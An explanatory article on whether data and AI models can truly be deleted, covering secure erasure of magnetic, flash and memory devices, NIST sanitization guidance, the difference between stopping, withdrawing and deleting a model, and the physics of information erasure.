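# Can digital information be fully deleted, and can an AI model be erased?

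## What it means to delete data, and what an AI model consists of

Data deletion is the removal of information from a computer or storage device so that nobody can read it again. People often say that we could simply unplug an AI system if it became dangerous, and also that nothing digital ever truly goes away. These sayings are in tension because an AI model is a set of computer files. If nothing digital ever goes away, unplugging a model would not get rid of it.

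The unplugging claim came up often in September 2026. Komando (2026) rejected it in the headline *“We’ll just unplug it” isn’t a plan*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the BBC that most AI labs have ways to unplug their systems, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Kill switch» για την ΑΙ*. The blogger Ulveon gives a fairly careful statement of the claim about deletion in *Deletion is never guaranteed*. Ulveon accepts that a user can irreversibly erase data in one particular place, but argues that the user cannot prove that no other copy exists somewhere else.

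Testing either saying takes some definitions, because people use "delete" for several different results and "unplug" for several different acts.

### A ladder of deletion

Suppose a tenant scans a passport, keeps the scan on a laptop and emails it to a letting agent. A year later, the tenant wants the scan gone. "Gone" could mean any of five things, each a stronger claim than the one before.

**Unlinked.** The tenant deletes the file and empties the recycle bin. The file system, the software that records where each file sits on the disk, now marks that space as free. The scan stays on the disk until another file is written over it, and nobody can predict when that will happen. Ulveon points out that a person who deletes a file and immediately shuts the computer down has a better chance of recovering it than one who keeps using the machine for an hour or a year.

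To **overwrite** the scan, the tenant needs software that writes zeros or random values to the exact place where it was stored. On some kinds of drive, the ordinary write command cannot reach that place.

**Infeasible to recover.** Here the claim is about what somebody else could achieve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the reference guide for American federal agencies, and Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the public draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, define sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". NIST kept the definition when it released the final version in September 2025. The last five words carry most of the weight. One person may try to get the passport scan back with nothing more than a keyboard, while a state intelligence service may bring a laboratory. Chandramouli and Hibbard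 therefore grade the methods:

- *Clear* protects against simple recovery through the device's normal interface.
- *Purge* defeats state-of-the-art laboratory techniques and leaves the device potentially reusable.
- *Destroy* defeats the same techniques and leaves a device that can never store data again.

A basic phone or an office printer can meet the lowest grade, clearing, while still holding its data. A factory reset that only removes the pointers to the files is enough, provided that the device's interface gives the user no way to retrieve them.

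The ladder ranks claims by strength, and a tenant doesn't have to follow it in order. If the laptop encrypts its disk, destroying every copy of the encryption key makes the scan unreadable even though nothing has overwritten it.

**Gone in every copy.** Even if the tenant destroys the laptop, the scan will still be in the sent-mail folder on the email provider's servers and in the agent's inbox. It may also be in a backup of the agent's computer or on a printout in a filing cabinet. To delete every copy, the tenant needs a complete list of the places where the scan exists and the authority to erase it in each. Neither is a matter of storage technology. Chandramouli and Hibbard explicitly assume that organizations can identify where their information is. They call this a critical first step but place it outside the scope of the guide, and they warn that an organization that skips it will probably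 lose control of some of the media holding its sensitive data.

**Shown to others to be gone.** The agent writes back that the scan is gone from all the agency's systems. This may be true, but the tenant would have received the same email if the agent had lied or forgotten about the backup. NIST's guide includes a sample "Certificate of Sanitization", a form on which an organization documents its sanitization work. The form is useful to an auditor who already trusts the organization, but it records only what someone did to a device and can't establish that no copy exists on a device it leaves out. Ulveon makes a similar point, that one can prove data is present by producing a copy but can never prove it is absent.

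The last two rungs, "gone in every copy" and "shown to be gone", are easily confused, but the second also requires evidence. A developer could erase every copy of an AI model and still have no way to convince anyone of it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development in the future, says that rival states might find it infeasible to verify that all copies of a model were gone, even if they were.

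### How digital copies differ from paper ones

A paper document mostly stays in one place. Copying it takes some labour and loses some quality. If somebody prints a photograph, scans the print and prints the scan, each generation loses detail. Ulveon contrasts this with an image file, which a user can copy 10,000 times, with the last copy identical to the first. Making those copies takes a single command.

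Copying also leaves the original unchanged, because the computer only has to read the file. An owner therefore cannot tell by inspecting the original whether anyone else has copied it. A log of who opened the file might help, if it covered the right machine at the right time and the person who took the copy could not edit it.

Most copying isn't deliberate, because computers do nearly everything by copying data. Ulveon explains that to show a picture on a monitor, the computer copies it from the disk into main memory, and then into the graphics processor's memory. The graphics processor copies it to the cable, and the screen copies it from the cable into its own memory. Most of these copies last only briefly, but backups and email attachments last for years, and their owners tend to forget them.

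Because digital copies are identical, the number destroyed does not measure progress unless it includes all of them. Erasing 9,999 of 10,000 files achieves nothing against the person who holds the last one, who has everything the first owner had and can quickly make another 9,999 copies. Burning nine of ten photocopies of a letter achieves more, because it makes the letter scarcer and the remaining copy may be barely legible.

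### Weights, code and instances

What people call "an AI" in conversation is made of several parts, which behave very differently when someone tries to get rid of them.

Current AI models are neural networks. A network turns its input, such as a question, into a list of numbers and passes that list through many layers of arithmetic. In a simple case, a layer computes *y = f(Wx)*, where *x* is the incoming list, *W* is a table of numbers called **weights**, and *f* is a simple fixed function. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights until the output is good. The developer saves the weights as files during and after training, and ordinary use of the network doesn't change them. Deleting these files works the same way as deleting the passport scan, although they are larger.

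A model's weights do not store each fact in a separate place, however. *A.I.’s un-learning problem* (Pastis, 2023) describes a case involving James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford. Zou had trained a model on records from UK Biobank, a health and genetic database covering 500,000 British residents, when he learned by email that some of the participants had withdrawn. A person's records can be deleted from a disk in the ordinary way, but the influence of these records had already spread across the model's weights. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, told Pastis that the only way to remove it was to retrain the model from scratch. The subject here is the separate problem of erasing a whole model, which is in one way simpler because it doesn't require knowing what any number in the file stands for.

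The **code** is the software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. A model in the full sense is both together, since the code produces only noise without the weights, which on their own are a very long list of numbers. The weights are harder to replace. Competent engineers who know a network's design can rewrite the code, but replacing lost weights means repeating the training. Pastis cites a reported remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

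An **instance** is one running process that has loaded the weights and is answering or acting. It also has a temporary working state, which consists of the text of the conversation so far and intermediate results that the software keeps to avoid recomputing them. A company can run many instances from the same weights at the same time, each with its own conversation and no information about the others. If one crashes, its working state may be lost. The operator can then start another instance from the same weights, and if somebody saved the transcript, the new instance can read it and continue.

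Whether each part survives a power cut depends on where it is held. Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish volatile storage, which loses its contents when the power is off, from non-volatile storage, which keeps them. A computer's working memory is volatile, and so is the fast memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. Hard disks and flash drives are non-volatile. Here, "memory" means the volatile kind and "storage" means the non-volatile kind.

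While a model is running, its weights exist both in a file in storage and in the copy that each instance has loaded into memory. The working state is normally only in memory, unless the software also saves it to disk, for example by logging conversations or saving an agent's notes. NIST's guide advises most organizations to focus sanitization on storage, because data there remain available to the next person who turns the device on.

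Barnett puts the size of the top open models, whose weights anyone may download, at around 1 terabyte (TB). A trillion weights at one byte each would take up that much space. A portable drive from an ordinary electronics shop can hold more than 1 TB, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that amount in a little over 13 minutes. The largest companies' private models may well be bigger, but they would have to be enormously bigger before their size became a serious physical obstacle to copying them.

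A model also needs much less hardware once training is over. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. Training a model or serving it to millions of users can take a data centre, but running a single copy does not.

### Stopping, withdrawing and deleting

Writers disagree about what "switching off" an AI means. In *Just switch it off*, Dahlgren says it would mean deleting a model's weights. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, describes a "kill switch" as the ability to interrupt what an AI agent is doing, which whoever deployed the agent can do by denying it computing power. Because deleting weights removes a file and a kill switch interrupts a process, people who argue about whether an AI can be switched off may be talking about different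 acts.

To **stop** a model is to end its running instances, whether through software or by cutting the power. The files stay where they are.

**Withdrawing** a model means ending other people's access to it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to that model fail after the retirement date. But Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and from now on of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 under this policy on January 5, 2026, as it reported in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Withdrawing a model is also different from stopping it. A developer can close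 a model to every customer and keep running it for its own staff, or stop every instance for an hour of maintenance while leaving customers' accounts intact.

Deleting a model means erasing its weights, which can be done more or less thoroughly. The US Federal Trade Commission can order a company to delete a model built on misused data, a penalty that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Pastis reported in 2023 that the commission had used it only a handful of times, including against Everalbum, which had trained a facial recognition system on people's biometric data without their permission. Lance Elliot, an AI specialist, warned Pastis that a deleted model can easily come back because other digital copies of it probably exist.

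A bill now before the US Congress would require large AI developers to be able to stop their models, but it does not mention deleting them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to maintain the ability to "stop inference" (stop running the model on new inputs), terminate user access, suspend particular accounts, and "shut down" the technology. It does not define how shutting down differs from stopping inference, though it lists them separately. It also suggests that a developer might move services that depend on a suspended model to an earlier version, which assumes that the developer still has that version's weights. A developer that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights, because the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu counts them among the forensic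 records that investigators would need to work out what had happened.

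## Erasing data from a single disk, flash drive or memory chip

Deleting a model has to start with erasing a single device that holds a copy of its weights, usually a magnetic hard disk, a flash drive or a memory chip. These devices store bits in physically different ways, so a method that works on one can fail on another. Much of the familiar advice about secure deletion, including overwriting a file many times, comes from work on magnetic disks and applies poorly to the flash drives in today's laptops and phones.

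### Magnetic disks

A hard disk contains spinning platters with a thin magnetic coating. A write head magnetizes tiny regions of the coating along circular tracks. In the simplest recording code that Gutmann describes in *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory* (1996), a change in magnetization from one region to the next stands for a 1, and no change stands for a 0. When the tenant from the earlier example deletes the passport scan, the regions that store it stay as they were until the head overwrites them.

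People have doubted for decades whether one such overwrite is enough. The newsletter writer J. B. Crawford (2021) describes an early demonstration in which researchers took readings from an erased disk with a spectrum analyser and used extensive mathematics to reconstruct the original contents with some confidence.

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, made the best-known argument that overwritten data can be recovered. A write head never follows exactly the same path twice, and the disk's coating doesn't respond to it evenly, so each write resets most of the magnetic regions but not all. The signal is about 0.95 if a 1 replaces a 0, and about 1.05 if it replaces another 1. The drive's own electronics read both as 1. But an attacker with a good oscilloscope could record the raw signal, calculate the ideal signal for the current data, and subtract it, leaving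 a faint trace of the earlier data. Gutmann thought that recovering one or two overwritten layers this way "isn't too hard".

A magnetic force microscope can detect still weaker traces. It maps the magnetization by moving a sharp magnetic tip across the surface and measuring the force at each point. The drive's read head averages over the whole width of a track, but the microscope can pick out the narrow strips at the edges where old data survive. Gutmann estimated that an image would take 2 to 10 minutes, and that a person could build a reasonably capable microscope of this general type for about $1,400. He concluded that each track holds an image of everything ever written to it, with older data progressively fainter.

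Gutmann's remedy was to flip each magnetic region back and forth as many times as possible. Before recording the user's bits, a disk translates them into a code that keeps the magnetic changes from falling too close together or too far apart, so the pattern that does the most flipping depends on the code. Gutmann worked out patterns for three families of codes. One family needed all 16 possible four-bit patterns, another needed three more, and he added extra rounds for the oldest, least dense disks. With some passes of random data, the full sequence came to 35. Crawford remarks that the number was so large partly just to be sure. Most of the rest of the reason was not knowing which code a disk used, so an owner who did know needed only some of the 35 passes.

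Gutmann's argument establishes that overwriting leaves a physical trace, but recovering a readable file takes more than that, and there is little public evidence on whether it can be done. Forensics Wiki's *Recovering overwritten data* says that people have debated the question for decades and published few hard facts. Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011) that they had worked closely with several government agencies and knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from a hard disk after a standard software overwrite, though there may have been a non-public one. Gutmann conceded that the oscilloscope method no longer worked in its simple form on the newest disks of 1996, which needed heavy signal processing just to read their current data.

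Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar tested the idea in *Overwriting Hard Drive Data* (2008), using a magnetic force microscope to look for earlier data on overwritten disks. Their most quoted result is a 56% chance of reading one overwritten bit correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A 56% chance of reading each bit correctly isn't enough to recover a file. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all eight bits of a byte right is 0.56⁸, or about 1%. For 1,000 bytes, it is 0.56⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10²⁰¹⁴, and almost all files are longer than that, since 1,000 bytes is less than a page of plain text.

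This calculation understates what an attacker could learn, though, because it counts a page with one wrong letter as a failure. Suppose an attacker could correctly read 90% of the bits on a very old disk with wide tracks. The chance of recovering 1,000 bytes perfectly would be only about one in 10³⁶⁶, yet the attacker could still learn a great deal because real files contain a lot of redundancy. A reader can often guess a damaged word from its neighbours, and a photograph with a tenth of its pixels wrong is still recognizable. AI weights also tolerate errors, since developers often round them to save space and the model still works.

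What matters for partial recovery is how much information each recovered bit carries. Information theory gives this as 1 − *H*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of reading the bit correctly and

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

measures the uncertainty that remains after the reading. (This assumes that errors are independent and that 0s and 1s are equally common.) At 90%, each stored bit yields about 0.53 bits of information, which is plenty. At 56%, it yields about 0.01. An attacker would need around 100 separately overwritten copies of the same bit to learn its value with any confidence. Ordinary redundancy doesn't come close to that. Suppose a text is so predictable that each letter, stored as eight bits, holds just one bit of real information. The attacker would get about 0.08 bits per letter, less than a tenth of what is needed.

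Model weights are no easier to recover. The errors they tolerate are mostly small, such as rounding 0.4137 to 0.41, but a misread bit is as likely to be the number's sign as its last digit. If a weight is stored as an eight-bit whole number and each bit is read correctly 56% of the time, the sign would be wrong 44% of the time. If the bits are also independent, the recovered number would have a correlation of only 0.12 with the true one. Over a 1 TB file, the attacker would collect at most about 10 gigabytes (GB) of information, spread so thinly that no single weight is known. Somebody retraining a model could conceivably use this as a hint, but it is very far from having the model.

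The 2025 revision of the American guide takes the same view of repeated passes. In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard write that overwriting typically hinders recovery even by state-of-the-art laboratory techniques. People used to make as many as 39 passes, but they advise against this because it adds very little protection. At 200 megabytes per second, one pass over a 1 TB disk takes a little under an hour and a half, and 35 passes take about two days.

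A single overwriting pass can miss data. A disk retires sectors that have become unreliable and redirects their addresses to other sectors, so ordinary write commands can't reach data left in the retired ones. A broken disk may not accept writes at all. The traditional solution in these cases is a degausser, which erases the platters with a strong magnetic field. It also erases the formatting that the drive needs to locate data, so the disk never works again. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that existing degaussers may be too weak for some newer disks, whose coatings resist magnetic fields more strongly.

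### Flash drives

Solid-state drives (SSDs), USB sticks and phones use flash memory, which has no moving parts. Each cell traps electric charge, and the amount of charge represents one or more bits. The charge stays in place without power.

Deletion on flash memory depends on how the drive writes and erases data. The drive writes data in pages, and writing can only change 1s to 0s. To turn any 0 back into a 1, the drive has to erase a whole block, which typically contained 64 to 256 pages in the chips that Wei and colleagues describe. Changing one page in place would therefore mean copying out the rest of the block, erasing the block and writing everything back.

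Erasing also wears the cells out. The chips in the study had rated lifetimes of 5,000 to 100,000 cycles. If a drive always put a frequently changed file in the same block, that block would fail long before the others. A small controller inside the drive prevents this by spreading the writes around, which is called *wear levelling*. The controller keeps a map from the addresses the computer uses to the physical pages that currently hold the data.

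Suppose the tenant's laptop has an SSD, and the tenant runs a program that overwrites the passport scan with zeros:

1. The program tells the drive to write zeros at the scan's address.
2. The controller picks a fresh, already erased page somewhere else and writes the zeros there.
3. It updates its map, so that the scan's address now leads to the zeros.
4. The old page, with the scan still on it, drops off the map. It stays intact until the controller needs the space and erases the whole block.

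Anyone who takes the drive apart and reads the chips directly can still find the scan, even though the tenant sees only zeros when reading the file back and reasonably concludes that it is gone. Ordinary deletion has the same weakness. Many computers follow it with a command called TRIM, which marks certain addresses on the drive as no longer needed, but Wei and colleagues say that this has no reliable effect on security.

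Drives also contain more flash than their advertised capacity, so that the controller always has erased blocks ready. The surplus was between 6% and 25% in the drives that Wei and colleagues tested. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash, of which the user can address 900 GB. The other 124 GB is enough space for the complete weights of many smaller AI models. It could hold old user data that ordinary write commands may not reach.

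#### Reading the chips directly

Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, measured how much data remains after erasure. They filled drives with a recognizable pattern, applied an erasure method, took the drives apart and read the raw contents of the chips with a device that cost $1,000 to build. They estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200 and require only moderate skill. In one trial, they put 1,000 small files on an SSD and found up to 16 stale copies of some of them. The drive's controller had made these copies automatically while reorganizing its blocks.

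They then tested methods for erasing a single file, including several government standards. They filled 1 GB files with different patterns, applied a different method to each, and looked for remaining data. The table gives some results, with ranges where repeated runs differed.

| Method | Share recovered from SSDs | Share recovered from a USB drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
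| Gutmann's 35 passes | 0.8–4.3% | 71.7% |
| US Department of Defense, 7 passes | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
| British government baseline standard | 6.3–58.3% | 0.6% |
| Random data | 6.2–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Mac OS X "secure empty trash" | 67.0% | 9.8% |

No method succeeded every time. The low figures also probably understate how much data the methods left behind, because most of the methods were tested on the same drive, and a later one could erase what an earlier one had missed. To limit this, Wei and colleagues ran the tests in three different orders and tested Gutmann's method on its own drive. His 35 passes still left more than two thirds of the file on the USB drive. Every pass wrote to the correct address, but after the first pass that address no longer pointed to the old data.

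Overwriting all the free space on a drive can leave most of the deleted data recoverable. Wei and colleagues did this 100 times on an SSD and still recovered between 79% and 87% of the deleted data. The free space visible to a computer is a list of addresses that doesn't correspond to the physical pages where stale data sit.

Overwriting the entire drive works better, because the controller eventually runs out of other places to put the new data. Two complete overwrites were enough on most of the unencrypted drives tested, but one drive still held about 1% of its data, roughly 1 GB, after 20 overwrites. That is enough space for many passport scans but only a small fraction of a large model's weights, and nobody could predict which parts of which files would survive.

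#### The drive's own erase command

Only the controller tracks where all the data is stored, so the natural solution is to let it do the erasing. Many drives have a built-in command for this. Wei and colleagues collected 12 drives, eight of which reported supporting the standard command of the time. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not check the result. The command worked reliably on four of the other seven. Two had a bug that made the command fail with an error unless the drive had recently been reset. The last drive reported success, but all its data was intact and the researchers could still open its file system as usual.

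A false report of success is worse than an error message, because the owner might sell the drive with data still on it instead of trying another erasure method.

It is unclear how well these results apply to drives on sale today. The study is 15 years old and covered a dozen models, none of which supported the more thorough "sanitize" command, then still a draft. Manufacturers have had time to fix their bugs, but the layout that causes the trouble is still in use. Chandramouli and Hibbard warned in 2025 that spare cells and wear levelling can make it infeasible for a user to remove all earlier data by overwriting, and that people who learned their habits on magnetic disks may be exposing data without knowing it. It seems safe to assume that overwriting a single file is still unreliable, but the failure rate of the built-in commands needs fresh testing, model by model.

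Strong magnets don't erase flash memory either, because it doesn't store data magnetically. Wei and colleagues put seven flash chips through a degausser that can thoroughly wipe modern hard disks, and every chip kept its data. An owner who degausses a mixed box of old drives may therefore leave the data on the SSDs readable.

Wei and colleagues proposed a method called *scrubbing*, which manufacturers could build into a drive so that it could properly erase a single file. A controller can't return a single page to all 1s, but it can turn the page's remaining 1s into 0s, which destroys the contents without erasing the rest of the block. On chips that stored one bit per cell, this caused no errors. On chips that stored two, scrubbing a page always corrupted the page that shared its cells, and on some chips it also damaged other data in the block. Scrubbing tended to work worst on the densest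 chips, which is discouraging because manufacturers have since packed cells even more tightly. The team tested the full scheme only in a simulated drive.

Encryption avoids most of these difficulties, because a drive that has encrypted everything from the start only has to destroy a short key. One of the tested drives did this in less than a second. But the owner has to trust that the controller destroyed the key. Wei and colleagues thought that trust "unduly optimistic" after seeing what some controllers did with a plain erase command.

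### Memory chips

Working memory needs constant power to hold data. In its most common form, dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), each bit is a small electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to refresh it many times a second. When a program closes, the operating system marks its memory as available, much as it does with a deleted file, and the contents may stay there until another program uses the space. When the power goes off, the refreshing stops and the charges drain.

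DRAM cells don't lose their charge instantly when the power is cut. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), J. Alex Halderman and colleagues described "cold boot" attacks, in which an attacker cuts a computer's power, quickly restarts it with a small program, and copies whatever is still readable in memory. Wei and colleagues cite such attacks as having recovered data from DRAM after the power was off. The main target is the encryption key, which a computer with an encrypted disk has to keep in memory while it is running. A thief who recovers those few dozen bytes can unlock the entire disk.

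GPU memory is also a kind of DRAM, so a server running an AI model may briefly hold a fading copy of the weights after it loses power. How long the copy remains usable would depend on the chips' design and temperature, so measurements on ordinary PC memory can't establish it.

For most purposes, the data that lingers in memory chips before fading hardly matters, because the storage system that loaded the model's weights still has a complete and stable copy. A large model is also usually spread over several GPUs, and an attacker would have to capture the contents of each one before they faded. The fading data becomes important only if somebody has already erased or encrypted the stored copy. The encryption key is then a more attractive target than the weights, because it is tiny and an attacker can correct a few errors in it by trial.

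To erase data in memory, someone can overwrite it before shutting down, or keep the machine switched off and under guard until the charges are gone. These methods don't fully address a slower effect, in which old data becomes imprinted on the memory device. Wei and colleagues point out that several physical mechanisms can cause this, which makes it hard to verify that the last analogue traces are gone. Such traces would be useful mainly to an opponent with a laboratory.

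### What the 2025 guide asks for

The three grades in NIST's guide fit these devices fairly closely. Overwriting the addresses a user can reach meets the lowest grade, *clear*, and protects well on a magnetic disk but weakly on flash. To *purge* a flash drive, the owner must use the drive's dedicated commands, which bypass the address map and either erase every block or destroy the encryption key. The third grade, *destroy*, means ruining the device itself.

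The guide's definition of sanitization by level of effort predates 2025. *NIST Special Publication 800-88, Revision 1* (Regenscheid, Feldman and Witte, 2015) used the same words for the previous edition, from 2014. The July 2025 draft also had an older-sounding glossary entry that defined media sanitization as making data unrecoverable "by both ordinary and extraordinary means". The definition by effort is easier to defend because an owner can ask what a particular opponent could do with a drive now, while nobody can test it against techniques that don't exist yet.

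The technical instructions, however, have mostly been removed. The 2014 edition had appendices that described how to sanitize each type of storage device. Apart from a section on encryption keys, NIST (2025) instead refers readers to an engineering standard, IEEE 2883, to the National Security Agency's specifications, or to a standard that their own organization has approved. The guide concentrates on how an organization should run a sanitization programme. According to the draft, removing the appendices should help the guide stay current for longer. A person with one old SSD and no access to the engineering standard will find the new edition less useful than the old one.

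In the new edition, Chandramouli and Hibbard also acknowledge that users of dedicated erase commands must trust the vendor to have implemented them properly, and may be unable to know for sure what a command does. They advise buyers to ask the vendor which areas a command does not erase and whether anyone has validated it.

The draft also removed almost all of the earlier language on verification. After clearing or purging a device, an organization should check that the tool finished and look for errors or anomalies, but it no longer needs to read back a sample of the contents unless its own rules require it. Dropping the read-back makes sense for stale flash pages, which the normal interface would never reveal. It makes less sense for the SSD that returned a success message and kept everything. That drive would have passed a status check, but reading back a single file would have exposed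 the failure in seconds. For something as valuable as the weights of a frontier model, a quick read-back seems well worth doing.

An owner who doesn't trust the drive can destroy it, but bending it, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. Shredding has become less dependable because devices now store more data in each square millimetre, so a small fragment can hold a lot. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverizing for anything but the least sensitive data. Their list of destructive techniques also includes burning the device to ash, melting it, and breaking it down into its constituents, for instance with acid.

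These methods work on both magnetic disks and flash chips. They don't depend on the controller's map or on a status message being accurate, and they destroy the data in the spare area too. So anyone who has the device and is willing to lose it can make its data unrecoverable by any known means.

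## What physics says about destroying information

Even if the laws of physics forbid destroying information, that does not help anyone read an erased file. A common objection to deletion is that even burning a drive to ash cannot destroy the information on it, and the physics behind this is mostly sound. *Experimental Test of Quantum No-Hiding Theorem* (2010), a report on a laboratory experiment, describes the rules of quantum theory as suggesting that "in the quantum world information can neither be created nor be destroyed". If that applied to files in the everyday sense, nobody could delete a model even from a single disk.

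### The cost of erasing a bit

The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), asked what the laws of physics require of a machine that erases data. He pictured a bit as a particle that can rest in either of two valleys separated by a hill, with the left valley standing for 0 and the right for 1. Erasing the bit means making the particle end up in the valley for 1, wherever it started.

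Somebody who knows that the particle is on the left can push it over the hill and get the energy back on the way down, so the move uses no net energy. A computer, however, has to apply the same procedure to a 0 and a 1. Landauer argued that no such procedure can work without friction. A frictionless procedure could be run backwards, and it would then send a particle at rest in the right-hand valley sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, but the laws of mechanics allow only one outcome from one starting point. With friction, the particle can settle in the right-hand valley from either start, but friction produces heat.

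The minimum amount of heat comes from counting states. Before the erasure the bit could be in two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Its entropy, which depends on the logarithm of the number of possible states, falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The total entropy of a closed system cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At temperature *T*, that means heat of

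*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

for each bit. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 1 TB model has 8 trillion bits, so physics requires at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules to erase it, which is about enough energy to lift a 2.5-milligram mosquito by one millimetre.

Landauer called heat on this scale "entirely negligible" in the computers of 1961, and it still is. A hard disk that draws 6 watts uses about 30,000 joules to overwrite 1 TB, more than a trillion times the minimum.

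The figure for the model assumes that every bit is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any pattern in the data lowers the minimum if the erasing procedure uses it, and an identical copy can lower it to zero. Charles Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, gives the example of subtracting one copy from another. The second copy becomes all zeros, but adding the first copy back would restore it, so the step loses no information and needn't produce any heat. An ideal machine could therefore delete all but one copy of a file without producing heat, and would have to produce heat only when deleting the last, but real computers don't work this way.

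Some philosophers of physics reject Landauer's principle. John Earman and John Norton argued, among other things, that a machine could perform even irreversible operations without raising the entropy of its surroundings. Bennett replies that their example contains a hidden erasure, in a step where two branches of a program merge. He concedes that the principle is in a sense just a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics, the rule that total entropy never falls. The dispute matters little for deletion, because if the critics are right, erasing a file takes even less energy.

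### Measuring the heat

The predicted heat is so small that nobody measured it directly for half a century. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) measured it in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, using something very close to Landauer's imaginary particle. Their bit was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser switched between two points 10,000 times a second, creating two traps side by side. The bead represented 0 when it was in the left trap and 1 when it was in the right.

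At full laser power, the barrier between the traps was so high that the bead would take about 3,000 seconds to hop across by chance. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier over one second, then moved the water cell so that the drag of the water pushed the bead to the right. Then they stopped pushing and raised the barrier again. They used the same procedure whether the bead started on the left or the right. A fast camera tracked the bead, and the team used the bead's speed and the force on it to calculate how much heat each run released into the water. They typically averaged more than 600 runs.

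As the push became longer, up to 40 seconds, the average heat released by an erasure fell towards *kT* ln 2 and levelled off there. Single runs sometimes released less heat than this limit because a random kick from the water molecules, rather than the push, had carried the bead across, but the average did not fall below it.

The measurement was not very precise, with an uncertainty of about 0.15 *kT* in each value. In *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), a fuller account of the experiment, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto fitted a curve to the heat at different speeds and found that it approached 0.72 *kT* for very slow erasures, compared with the predicted 0.693 *kT*. The bead also ended up in the wrong trap at least 5% of the time, usually because it hopped back before the barrier had risen. Incomplete erasure requires less heat, so the team had to correct for this by averaging only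 the runs that had worked. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), which reports a later experiment with a different kind of trap, accordingly calls the bead experiment a first test under partial erasure.

A more basic criticism is that the experiments counted only part of the energy. According to *Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019), the bead experiment measured the heat the bead gave off but not the work of reshaping the trap, which would add at least several *kT*. The criticism seems fair if the result is presented as the full energy needed to erase a bit. But including that work can only raise the total, which would have to be far larger to matter in practice. Bérut and colleagues estimated in 2012 that ordinary digital circuits used about 1,000 times Landauer's minimum for each logical operation. At that rate, erasing a 1 TB model would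 still take only about 0.00002 joules.

Researchers have since moved from beads to electronics. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) describes how a team measured the charge in silicon DRAM cells electron by electron. They found that the practical limits on this hardware are stricter than Landauer's. This is useful to chip designers, but it doesn't make erasure any less possible.

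### Where an erased bit goes

The heat from an erasure also carries away a record of what the bit used to be. Suppose the bead has ended up on the right. It may have started on either side, and nothing about the bead now reveals which. If the water were also in exactly the same state in both cases, two different pasts would have led to one identical present. The basic laws of motion rule that out, so the water must be different:

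- bit 0, surroundings *E* → bit 1, surroundings *E*₀
- bit 1, surroundings *E* → bit 1, surroundings *E*₁

*E*₀ and *E*₁ may have the same temperature and be indistinguishable with any instrument, but they can't be the same state. As the molecules collide, the difference between the states soon spreads into correlations, meaning how the motion of one molecule depends on the motions of the others, and is no longer found in any particular molecule.

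Quantum mechanics has the same feature, which physicists call *unitarity*. In a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with the outside, different states always remain different, so the present state determines the past one. A disk is not a closed system because it warms the air around it. The complete record of an erased file would have to include the disk, the room, and everything that the heat and light from the erasure have reached.

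### The no-hiding and no-deleting theorems

People often cite two theorems to support the claim that information is indestructible. One of them, the no-hiding theorem, concerns where the information can go. Samuel Braunstein and Arun Pati proved it in *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations* (2007).

In ordinary computing, two pieces of data can together hold information that neither holds alone. Suppose Alice wants to send one secret bit. She tosses a coin, flips the bit if the coin lands heads, and sends the result. The message and the coin toss are each random on their own, but anyone who has both can recover the secret, which exists only in the correlation between them.

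Braunstein and Pati showed that a quantum state can't be completely hidden in this way between a system and its surroundings. If a process removes every trace of the state from the system, the surroundings must hold all of it, and someone with access only to the surroundings could in principle restore it perfectly. The proof assumes that the process obeys the standard rules of quantum mechanics, including unitarity, and that the same process works on any quantum state. The conclusion holds approximately for slightly imperfect processes.

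The theorem supports the idea that quantum information survives erasure, but the information ends up outside the erased object. An investigator who has only a perfectly erased disk therefore cannot recover it.

Physicists still dispute whether black holes destroy information. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes evaporate into radiation that doesn't depend on what fell in, but unitarity requires the information to survive. Braunstein and Pati argued that hiding the information in correlations between the radiation and the black hole's interior cannot resolve the conflict, and that either unitarity or Hawking's calculation must therefore fail.

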